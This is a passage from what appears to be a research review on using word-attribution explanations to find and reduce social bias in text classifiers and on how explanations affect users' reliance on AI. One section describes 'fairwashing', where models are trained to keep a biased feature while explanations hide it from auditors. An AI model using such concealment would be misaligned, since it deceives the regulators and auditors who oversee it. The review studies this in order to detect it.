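Occlusion and most of the L2 variants did well across models and kinds of bias. The averages of the same gradients did badly, much as they had when Bastings and colleagues used them to look for planted cues. Wang and colleagues think this is because an average depends on getting the direction of a word's effect right.

The best correlation between reliance and unfairness was much lower for Qwen3-4B than for BERT. Squaring the correlations shows that reliance accounted for roughly 44 per cent of the variation in unfairness on BERT but only about 10 per cent on Qwen3-4B.

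Faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would find bias. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the network's layers, had the best comprehensiveness on BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Occlusion using absolute values had the strongest correlation with unfairness, despite having almost the worst comprehensiveness. A developer who chose a method by its comprehensiveness would have found less of the race bias than one who used attention weights.

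Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words in a text, not just the group words that reliance depends on. It also measures the effect of removing words, while unfairness measures the effect of replacing one group with another.

The treatment of signs probably explains the odd result for occlusion on BERT. If "mosque" counts strongly against a toxic label, its score is large and negative. Dropping the sign ranks "mosque" among the most important words, and deleting the word raises the probability of the toxic label, which lowers comprehensiveness. But dropping the sign helps an auditor, because a strong effect in either direction can indicate that the model treats groups differently.

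We would also expect occlusion to do well, because it is so similar to individual unfairness. Occlusion deletes "Muslim", individual unfairness replaces it with "Christian", and both measure how far the probability moves. The correlation for attention on BERT is more informative, because attention weights don't come from altering the comment, but attention did poorly on Qwen3-4B.

The model's confidence may account for some of the gradient results. Suppose that changing a group word lowers the model's raw score for "toxic", before conversion to a probability, by 0.5. A probability of 0.60 then falls by about 12 points, while a probability of 0.99 falls by less than 1. Gradients of the probability also shrink when a model is confident. Both measures would therefore be high for uncertain predictions and low for confident ones, whatever the explanation shows about the group word. The study doesn't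 test whether flagging uncertain predictions would work as well.

As with toxicity, occlusion and the L2 variants found the sentiment predictions that changed when the gender did, in a test on 1,000 tweets that mentioned men or women. The test is small, however, and doesn't involve decisions about loans, jobs or medical care.

### People and language models as auditors

An automatic correlation doesn't show that a person could find the bias by looking at highlighted words. Wang and colleagues tested this with six annotators and 48 comments that mentioned race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. For each comment, the annotators first judged its toxicity themselves. They then saw three explanations and rated each from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to interpret and for how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how well the bias ratings matched the measured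 unfairness:

| Explanation | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signs removed | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Input times gradient, average | −0.078 | 2.439 |

The explanation the annotators found easiest to interpret was one of the least useful for finding bias. They also did better when occlusion showed only the size of each word's effect than when it showed the direction too. Four of the six annotators said explanations without direction helped them more.

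The sample had only 48 comments, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The annotators knew they were looking for racial bias and never rated bias without seeing an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. The model had classified every comment in the sample correctly, so the audit left out false alarms about harmless comments, which are among the mistakes a moderator would most want to catch.

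Language models did worse as judges of bias. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced its own predictions, it answered yes for only 86 of 4,000. Those 86 had an average individual unfairness of 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the model had flagged some of its fairest predictions. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better. It flagged 399 of Qwen3-4B's predictions, which averaged 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

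The researchers also asked the models to name the five words that had most influenced a prediction, and flagged the prediction if any of those words indicated a race. This worked moderately well for Qwen3-4B, where flagged predictions averaged 3.55 points and the others 1.49. But flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradient scores on group words produced a much larger gap, with averages of 5.02 and 0.09 points. Even if confidence explains part of that result, a developer with access to the model's parameters would do better to use the gradients than to ask the model which words influenced its prediction.

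### Choosing the fairest of several models

A developer often wants to release the fairest of several candidate models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT, one ordinary and six with a standard remedy for bias, and did the same with RoBERTa. They also compared four ways of prompting each larger model. They ranked the candidates by average reliance on group words in a validation set, and checked that ranking against the models' individual unfairness on separate test comments.

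Some explanation methods ranked the models well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently. Swapping the group words in the validation set and measuring unfairness directly worked better. For the larger models, it ranked the candidates perfectly, although this is easier with only four candidates. This check needed no more than 500 comments and often takes less computation than generating explanations.

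A likely reason is that attribution scores have no common scale across models. Suppose model A has an average reliance of 0.05 and model B has 0.10. If a remedy for bias shrank all of model A's scores, including those for words unrelated to race, A could still be the less fair of the two. Edin and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared deletion scores across models. The scale stays the same within one model, so a method can flag biased predictions and still fail to identify the fairest model.

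Neither approach predicted disparities in error rates. Even when the researchers measured those disparities directly on the validation set, the ranking of models agreed with the test results no better than chance. A developer who cares about equal error rates may need many more labelled comments to choose between models, even with explanations.

### Penalising reliance on group words

Developers can also use explanations to change what a model learns. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech detection in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Their ordinary BERT classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, apparently because it contained the word "black". The researchers wanted the model to use such words only in combination with their context.

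They measured each word's importance by a form of occlusion called sampling and occlusion. It masks the word many times, each time with different neighbouring words supplied by a language model, and averages the fall in the model's score for "hate". Varying the neighbours separates the effect of the word from the effect of one particular phrase. During training, they added a penalty for every group word w in the text:

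loss = classification error + α × Σ (importance of w)²

A larger α more strongly discourages the model from relying on the group words. The penalty applies to a word's importance averaged over many contexts, so the model can still learn that the word is hateful in some of them.

They trained the model on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained group words. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten training runs, in per cent:

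| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab posts | Hateful posts found | Articles left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Group words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

The strong penalty cut false alarms on the articles from about 22 to 10 per cent, with little change in F1 on Gab. Deleting the group words cut false alarms as much, but the model then missed more hateful posts. A reader often can't recognise hatred of a group without knowing which group the post is about. F1 varied by about three points between runs, so the penalty's advantage over deletion is modest. With plain occlusion instead of the sampling method, a weak penalty gave about the same F1 and false-alarm rate as deletion.

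After training, the word "Muslim" had dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" had risen. The drop alone doesn't show that the model had improved, because training penalized high importance scores for group words. The fall in false alarms is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any explanation.

Wang and colleagues tried similar penalties with several attribution methods. Accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary models, and the disparity in missed toxic comments fell for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, and all the group disparities fell for religion. The most consistent results came from attention and from input times gradient combined with the L2 norm.

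Their figures for integrated gradients show that not every measure improved. These are for race bias in BERT, in percentage points, and lower is better. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the individual numbers in each word's score, and the L2 penalty uses their L2 norm:

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Disparity in false alarms | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
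| Disparity in missed toxic comments | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Two of the four measures became worse. Both had started low, so the large fall in missed toxic comments may outweigh this, but that is for the developer to judge. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure, so the four figures in a column can come from different models. A company can release only one of these models, which may not achieve all the improvements.

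The largest reductions came from combining the penalty with standard debiasing methods. For race, average individual unfairness was 1.47 points with the L1 version of input times gradient, 0.55 with data augmentation using swapped comments, and 0.001 with both, so the combined model's predictions hardly changed when the race in a comment did. But Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for these combinations. Augmentation with swapped comments widened the disparities in error rates when used alone, and the combined method could do the same.

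In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) evaluated training on human rationales for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On texts like those in the training data, no version did significantly better than ordinary training, but many did better on unfamiliar texts. For example, one model trained on short film reviews classified longer reviews with 95.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.8 per cent with ordinary training. On unfamiliar texts, a general list of sentiment words often worked about as well as marking every review separately.

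These results, though not about social bias, fit those of Kennedy and colleagues. Their penalty also relied on a word list and helped most on newspaper articles unlike the training posts. Testing accuracy on data similar to the training data could miss this benefit. But it isn't guaranteed. When Joshi and colleagues used a version of UNIREX to produce the word scores, accuracy on the longer film reviews fell as low as 74.7 per cent.

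### Models that hide their reliance

Training can lower a penalty on the scores of group words without making the model treat the groups more equally. Suppose a comment has a 0.70 probability of being toxic with "Muslim" and 0.40 with "Christian". Training could make the output flat around each word's embedding, so that a tiny change to either embedding has no effect. The gradient on each word would then be zero, and an auditor who relied on it would find nothing wrong, even though swapping the two words would still change the probability by 30 percentage points.

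Three papers from 2020 showed, broadly, that developers can train models to keep using a sensitive feature while explanations give it little importance: *You Shouldn't Trust Me* by Dimanov and colleagues, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by Slack and colleagues, and *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* by Pruthi and colleagues. Balkır and colleagues call this fairwashing and note that it works against methods based on gradients and methods that alter the input. A company could therefore present reassuring explanations of a biased model to a regulator.

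To check whether their own penalties had this effect, Wang and colleagues took versions of BERT they had trained to rely less on words for race and again compared reliance with individual unfairness. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants still flagged the predictions that remained biased. Attention became much less useful, especially on models trained with an attention penalty, and integrated gradients became somewhat less useful on models trained with a gradient penalty. A developer who uses one method in training should therefore audit the model with another.

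They suggest that Dimanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they looked only at the size of the scores. Even when a penalty makes all the scores small, the largest may still belong to the most biased predictions.

This helps an honest developer, but it doesn't settle the problem of deliberate deception. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of their penalties to make the models fairer, whereas a dishonest developer would try to preserve the bias and defeat the specific explanation method an auditor uses. An auditor also can't tell how large a score should be, since a low average might come from a fair model or from one that hides its bias well. Swapping the group words avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the model's predictions directly.

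### Beyond the list of group words

Swapping and sensitive-token reliance both require a list of group words. A developer who has the list can measure individual unfairness directly by running the model once more for each other group, rather than estimating it from an explanation.

Explanations can still help when a swap would produce a strange text. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" in a comment about breaking the fast at the end of Ramadan produces a sentence that few people would write, and the predicted probability may change for that reason alone. A gradient can be computed on the original comment, and it also shows how the word "Ramadan", which the list may not include, affected the prediction.

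The list doesn't need to be complete. Wang and colleagues calculated reliance from a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. With the short list, flagging worked almost as well as with the full list, and training was only slightly less effective. The test covered words missing for a gender that the researchers already had in mind, so it doesn't show that explanations would reveal prejudice against a group, such as disabled people, that nobody had thought to include.

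Attribution scores may be more useful for drawing up the list. Kennedy and colleagues found their 25 group words by reading the highest-weighted words in a simple classifier that only counted words. They also averaged each word's importance to BERT across the Gab test posts. The top 20 included "mosques", "Jews", "Islam" and "Mexican", so a developer without a list could have seen that the model reacted strongly to religion and nationality.

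The same ranking contained "nitrous" and "nihon", a Japanese name for Japan. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and these two begin with the same letters as a common racial slur, so the model had probably learned to react to the shared piece. Few people would think to test "nitrous", but once it appears in a ranking, a developer can check its effect by replacing it with another word and running the model again.

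This kind of search depends on the texts the developer examines. An attribution method explains one prediction at a time, and Balkır and colleagues point out that the user must choose which predictions to look at, usually with a bias already in mind. Adebayo and colleagues failed to detect unknown cues in image models, which is another reason for caution. If "Mexican" has a high score in five comments, the developer still doesn't know whether the problem affects all comments about Mexicans or only those about immigration.

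A reader can also fail to recognise a bias that is present in the scores. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is biased against a dialect mainly because it flags reclaimed slurs, whose friendly use can also mislead annotators. The explanation would highlight the slur, and a developer unfamiliar with this use would accept it as a good reason for the label. The explanation would be both faithful and plausible, but it would hide the bias from that developer.

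Other biases aren't tied to particular words. Training methods that protect the privacy of the people in a dataset reduce accuracy, and Balkır and colleagues cite evidence that the loss is greater for under-represented groups. Highlighting words in a misclassified comment wouldn't show that the privacy method had contributed to the error. A developer would have to compare error rates between groups and then investigate the training.

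Explanations also can't show which associations a model should use. Someone has to decide, for example, that a model shouldn't link nurses with women. A model may make this link because most nurses are women, and the link will hold in new data too. Balkır and colleagues argue that methods for removing misleading correlations won't necessarily remove it, because it reflects a real inequality.

Explanations can help assess whether a model's procedure is fair, for example by showing that it ignores names and pronouns. Most fairness measures instead assess its outcomes by comparing error rates or acceptance rates. An employer's model might ignore every gendered word and still reject more women because it penalises gaps in employment. An employment gap would then be the faithful rationale for those rejections, and whether it is a fair reason depends on what the job requires and who tends to have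 gaps.

Developers can search for unlisted influences without attribution scores. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by having a language model propose attributes. Their method can find influences that involve no single word, such as formal writing, but only if the language model proposes them. Word attribution scores cover every word in the text, but a person must notice what the words have in common. A developer could use both methods to collect suspected influences, then test each one by changing the text. For dialect, that would mean rewriting whole comments in standard English without changing their meaning, preferably with help from people who speak the dialect.

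## Experiments with end users

Storek and colleagues' second claim is that rationales improve end users' understanding of a model's predictions. Researchers have used "understanding" for at least four outcomes:

- People feel that they understand the model.
- They can predict what it will do with a new input.
- They notice when one of its predictions is wrong.
- They make better decisions with its help.

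An explanation that helps users in one way may not help them in others. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on the word "Friday". Users who are shown "superb" as the rationale may wrongly feel that they understand the classifier. Users who are shown "Friday" can predict its behaviour and will probably distrust it, but they still have to read each review to find the right label.

### Feeling that one understands

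In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 118 people to judge whether film reviews were favourable, with help from a BERT classifier. A control group saw the ten words with the highest LIME scores in each review. A second group first picked out the words that mattered to them in ten sample reviews, and a third group agreed or disagreed with LIME's choices in the same samples. The researchers used each person's answers to train a small model to predict which words that person would consider relevant. In the next 20 reviews, the display greyed out any highlighted words that this model classified as irrelevant.

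People who saw these selective explanations rated the AI as more useful and reported understanding it better. They also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra task at the start. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The researchers asked people whether they felt they understood the AI, but didn't test whether they did.

In another experiment, higher ratings went with worse performance. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave each of 136 people eight questions about short passages, each with an answer supposedly from an AI. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge which. Seven groups also saw support for the answer, either highlighting in the passage or a written text, and two saw neither.

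Participants rated highlighting made by people 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlighting from integrated gradients. They judged 81 per cent of the answers correctly with integrated gradients, 72 per cent with the human highlighting and 79 per cent with no explanation, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Across participants, accuracy correlated negatively with trust in the AI (−0.38), the explanations' rated helpfulness (−0.26) and satisfaction (−0.25).

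This result comes partly from the experiment's design. When half of an AI's answers are wrong, a person who trusts it will make many mistakes, but the same person would do well with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some groups had only 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say the experiment was too small to detect modest differences in accuracy. The correlations still show that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance, but they don't show that well-liked explanations make people's judgement worse in general.

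### Predicting the model

None of these participants had to predict what the model would do next. Mayne and colleagues tested how well observers could do this, but the observers were language models. People who can predict a model may not use it any better. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared tasks in which people predicted an AI's output with tasks in which they made decisions with its help. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that study, neither the results of the prediction tasks nor people's ratings carried over to the decisions.

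Lai and colleagues describe a theory that helps explain this. Highlighted words can show a person how a model decides, but to detect an error, the person also needs an idea of how the model should decide. "Friday" looks wrong as a reason because people know that the day of the week doesn't make a film good. A highlighted blood-test result might mean nothing to a patient, who could learn to predict the model's output from it without noticing a mistake.

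*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written explanations. Predicting a model means knowing how it would treat a changed input, while users of a deployed model have to decide whether to trust the answer it gives them.

### Noticing the model's errors

An explanation can expose an error if it looks illogical or contradicts something the user knows, but it can also make the error more convincing. According to Pafla and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's predictions, whether or not the predictions were right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites two studies from 2025 with the same result.

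Researchers call the acceptance of wrong predictions over-reliance. Overall accuracy can hide it, because in a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy = share of right predictions × rate of accepting them + share of wrong predictions × rate of rejecting them

Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 10 percentage points. People's accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, although they have become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the model is right only half the time, the same explanation leaves their accuracy unchanged.

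Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tested people with legal training on a harder task. Participants read a confidentiality agreement and decided whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They had seven minutes per claim and could see a language model's prediction and its confidence. The researchers compared five versions of the task, with 35 to 40 people in each and 1,108 judgements in total. In four versions, participants also had an imagined job and the option to answer "don't know". The table shows how often they were right, in per cent:

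| Version | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 76.0 | 28.1 |
| With imagined job | 77.3 | 14.3 |
| With job and feedback | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| With job, feedback and highlighted words | 87.0 | 14.8 |
| With job, feedback and influential training examples | 86.3 | 15.4 |

When the model was wrong, people were right at most about 28 per cent of the time, in a version without an explanation. With highlights or training examples, they were right about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent in the version with feedback but no explanation. But the model was wrong on only about 11 per cent of its test cases, so each version probably had about 25 to 30 such judgements, and three or four of them could account for the gap.

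Some of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the official labels. In a smaller follow-up, 43 people reviewed claims that the model had supposedly got wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of their judgements and changed the official label for 11, which raised the participants' F1 score on those 29 from 34.9 to 79.4 per cent. The revised score favours the participants, because the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Still, doubtful labels may also partly explain the low figures in the main experiment.

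Written explanations can also disguise errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026) on this danger. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, which seems to be the paper by Palta and colleagues, people rated possible answers to common-sense questions. When shown a language model's argument for an answer, they rated implausible wrong answers higher and highly plausible right answers lower, so good and bad answers looked more alike.

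Lai and colleagues' second experiment shows that highlighted words can reduce over-reliance. It again used selective explanations, but the researchers used earlier participants' combined answers to choose which words to grey out, so the 161 new participants had no extra work. As before, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. With randomly chosen reviews, people who saw selective explanations accepted 31.5 per cent of the wrong predictions and had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent, while people who saw ordinary LIME highlights accepted 44.4 per cent and had an accuracy of 74.6 per cent.

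These figures imply that both groups accepted about 94 or 95 per cent of the correct predictions. The selective explanations therefore helped people spot errors without making them more sceptical of correct predictions, probably because the greyed-out words were often misleading. In reviews the classifier got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label rose from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent.

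The improvement didn't appear in two other groups, who all saw the same fixed set of 20 reviews. In the first experiment, participants' mistakes on that set had been concentrated on two reviews, so the set may have been a poor test. There was also no group without explanations, so the selective explanations were better than ordinary highlights but may not have been better than the prediction alone.

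### Making better decisions

Alufaisan and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared giving people a prediction and an explanation with giving them the prediction alone, and found no conclusive benefit from adding the explanation. Later reviews found much the same. Pafla and colleagues cite one that found only nine suitable experiments among hundreds and no significant effect on accuracy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a larger 2024 review in which explanations didn't significantly improve decisions either.

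People can also do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. In the contract experiment, participants scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model in every version. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think the main difficulty is time. Checking a claim properly takes a person several minutes, after which they no longer need the model.

They suggest sending people only the claims that the model is likely to get wrong. By their estimate, this would cut the reviewing time for 2,091 claims from 123 hours to 14. A second model would have to pick out those claims, and the best one they tried found only 30 per cent of the errors. When they gave two such models the highlighted words as extra input, both found fewer errors.

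One recent experiment had much better results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Participants saw an AI's prediction alone or with one of three kinds of support. All the figures are in per cent:

| Support | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
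| Prediction only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

With the language model's explanations, people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. The three columns are consistent only if the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw only the prediction would therefore have done better by accepting every answer. Those who saw the language model's explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points. They also rated these explanations highest, so ratings matched performance in this case.

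An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against the text. That may be why the explanations helped people recover from errors here. If so, the result is less likely to hold for a medical diagnosis that a patient cannot check.

### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues propose a way to work out how much an explanation could help on a given task. They use decision theory, which scores each choice by how well it turns out. Write R for the highest average score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with certain information. In simplified form, three quantities matter:

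possible gain = R(the full text) − R(no information about the case)

remaining gain = R(the full text) − R(people's own judgements)

actual gain = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

For instance, suppose half the reviews on a hotel website are fake. Guessing with no information about a review gives a score of 0.50. An ideal reader of the text might reach 0.90, while ordinary people reach 0.55. The possible gain is 0.40 and the remaining gain is 0.35. If an explanation raises people's score to 0.65, the actual gain is 0.10, less than a third of the remaining gain.

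Under these definitions, an ideal reader who has the text and the prediction learns nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from those two inputs. Explanations can be useful only because real people miss information or combine it badly. If people already do a task about as well as the text allows, an explanation can add little.

Guo and colleagues applied this to the results of two earlier experiments. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were favourable. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

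| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights from attribution scores | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the most likely label | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the most likely label | −1 (−2 to 0) |

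All three types of explanation helped people detect fake reviews, which they did badly on their own. On the book and beer reviews, where people can already tell whether a review is favourable, none of the four types tested changed accuracy by more than two points.

This account fits the results well, but Guo and colleagues developed it after the results were known, and two experiments are too few to confirm it. The ideal score is also an estimate. Because each text appears only once, a program could reach a perfect score by memorising the labels, so the researchers first sort similar texts into groups. For the hotel reviews, they also had to recreate the explanations because the original data didn't include them.

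The kind of information people see matters as well as the amount. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Seeing passages found by a search tool, instead of reading the whole document, made them faster with about the same quality. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially when answers were long. The explanation gave them another opinion to judge instead of text they could check the answer against.

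Sun reports a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues (2026) that suggests people can resist a bad explanation when they have evidence. Participants saw highlighted words, a written explanation or step-by-step reasoning. None of these increased over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more.

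### Whether people read the explanation

Spillner and colleagues planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants hardly looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants saw a table of facts and made a first choice. They then saw the AI's prediction, which came with an explanation in most groups, and made a final choice.

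In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. The case was the easiest of the set, and the AI's answer matched everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read the explanation closely. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI's answer matched their first choice as when it didn't.

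This makes it harder to rely on users to catch biased decisions. A loan officer who already intends to refuse an applicant has little reason to read the explanation when the model also recommends refusal. If the explanation mentions the applicant's religion, the officer may well miss it.

The AI helped participants raise their accuracy from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one, close to the AI's own 73 per cent. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Written explanations persuaded people without experience of AI to switch almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent of cases) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). For people with experience, the figures were 36.9 and 51.1 per cent.

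These results come from an exploratory analysis of tabular data, and the differences between groups may not be due to the explanation format alone. The groups with highlighting or no explanation saw predictions that the researchers had scripted, while the groups with written explanations or bar charts saw a real model's predictions.

Forcing people to think first doesn't fully solve the problem of over-reliance. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues made participants wait before they could see the prediction, and over-reliance remained high. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites research in which such measures reduced over-reliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' data, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it, which could protect them from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

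### Faithful explanations and merely plausible ones

Most of these experiments can't show whether faithfulness matters to users, because the researchers didn't vary it:

| Experiment | Source of the explanations | Varied faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, reanalysed by Guo and colleagues | Attribution scores, similar reviews or random words | Yes, roughly |
| Lai and colleagues | LIME, with or without greyed-out words | No |
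| Pafla and colleagues | Attribution scores, people or ChatGPT | No, and didn't measure it |
| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Attribution scores and influential training examples | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | Scores worked out backwards from scripted answers, or SHAP (a Shapley-value method) | Not as a planned comparison |

Some of the explanations had little or no connection to the model they appeared to explain. Pafla and colleagues told participants that every explanation came from the AI, but people had written some of them to justify their own answers. ChatGPT wrote others to justify the answers of a BERT model, whose workings it couldn't examine. These conditions tested how people respond to plausible explanations. The 2026 experiments on LSAT questions, document checking and fact-checking compared kinds of support, but none compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful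 one.

Another problem with selective explanations is that they become more useful by de-emphasising words that influenced the model. If a classifier relied on "Friday", people would call the word irrelevant and the display would probably grey it out. This may help someone who only wants to know whether a review is favourable, but it would hurt a user who wants to know what the classifier relies on, even though the word would still be visible.

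The experiment on fake hotel reviews is the closest to a direct test. Real highlights improved accuracy by 10 points and random ones by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the highlights being faithful. Highlighting of any kind may have made participants read more carefully, or made the AI seem more trustworthy. If the AI detected fake reviews better than the participants did, following it more often would have raised their accuracy whatever the highlights showed.

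Even this comparison doesn't isolate faithfulness, because random highlights also look less sensible than real ones. A better experiment would use two equally convincing explanations of the same prediction, only one of which is faithful to the model. Zaman and Srivastava created roughly such pairs when they made two copies of a model encode different false claims about the capital of France. Showing these pairs to people would test whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation does more harm than no explanation.

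## What practitioners do with explanations, and what the law asks of them

Storek and colleagues' third claim is that rationales let practitioners make better-informed ethical choices about deployment. Few records of these choices are public, so researchers have mostly interviewed practitioners.

### Why practitioners want explanations

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers contacted 94 people and considered only those with experience of explanation methods, so the sample leaves out developers who release text models without explaining them. The list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the limitations section gives nine and six. One participant worked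 at a start-up's research lab, which may account for the difference.

Thirteen of the 15 practitioners wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output, for example to win users' trust or comply with regulations. One consultant used them to reassure clients, such as doctors, who were afraid to adopt a model without explanations. The paper's summary of motives lists debugging for four people, and its text mentions three more people with that motive. Finding social bias isn't among the listed motives, though broader aims such as accountability could include it.

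These motives favour different kinds of explanation. A developer looking for a fault needs a faithful rationale, while a consultant trying to reassure a client has an incentive to prefer a plausible one.

Seven participants worked on projects that required explanations, including projects in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. Another five treated explanations as an extra feature, and three hadn't considered them in their projects.

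All 15 practitioners used methods that alter the input. Eight mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME, and six also used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. They applied these methods to tasks such as detecting hate speech and deciding insurance claims. However, occlusion did better than KernelSHAP in Wang and colleagues' small audit, so a method's popularity isn't a good guide to whether it will find bias.

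Most of the systems were classifiers, and the interviews ended in September 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the self-explanations of newer models. Dhaini and colleagues expected practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they moved to large language models, where both methods need too much computation. They left that question for a later study.

### How practitioners judge an explanation

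Only four of the 15 participants said that their explanation methods met their goals. The paper describes the other 11 (73 per cent) as having low satisfaction. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of 15, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 48 to 89 per cent.

Participants wanted explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, but many had trouble telling whether an explanation was good. They had no agreed measures and no benchmarks for comparing methods. Some wanted more datasets with human rationales to use as the correct answers. Comparing explanations with human rationales measures plausibility, so planted cues would be a better test of faithfulness.

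They also described more ordinary obstacles, such as slow calculations, poorly maintained software and weak results in languages other than English. An engineer who explains a model's predictions about medical texts may not know enough medicine to tell whether a highlighted term is a good reason for the prediction.

In an earlier study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanations, and the rest described how their organisations used them. These organisations generally treated the judgement of subject experts as the standard for a correct explanation, which suggests that practitioners rely on experts when they lack a good test.

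One organisation that explains credit-risk models for financial institutions found that LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition more than Shapley values did. LIME may have been the less reliable method, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model would also clash with intuition. Herman warned against choosing explanation methods by how well they match human intuition.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists often over-trusted or misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Both 2020 studies predate the wide use of large language models, and neither was mainly about text.

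### Who sees the explanations

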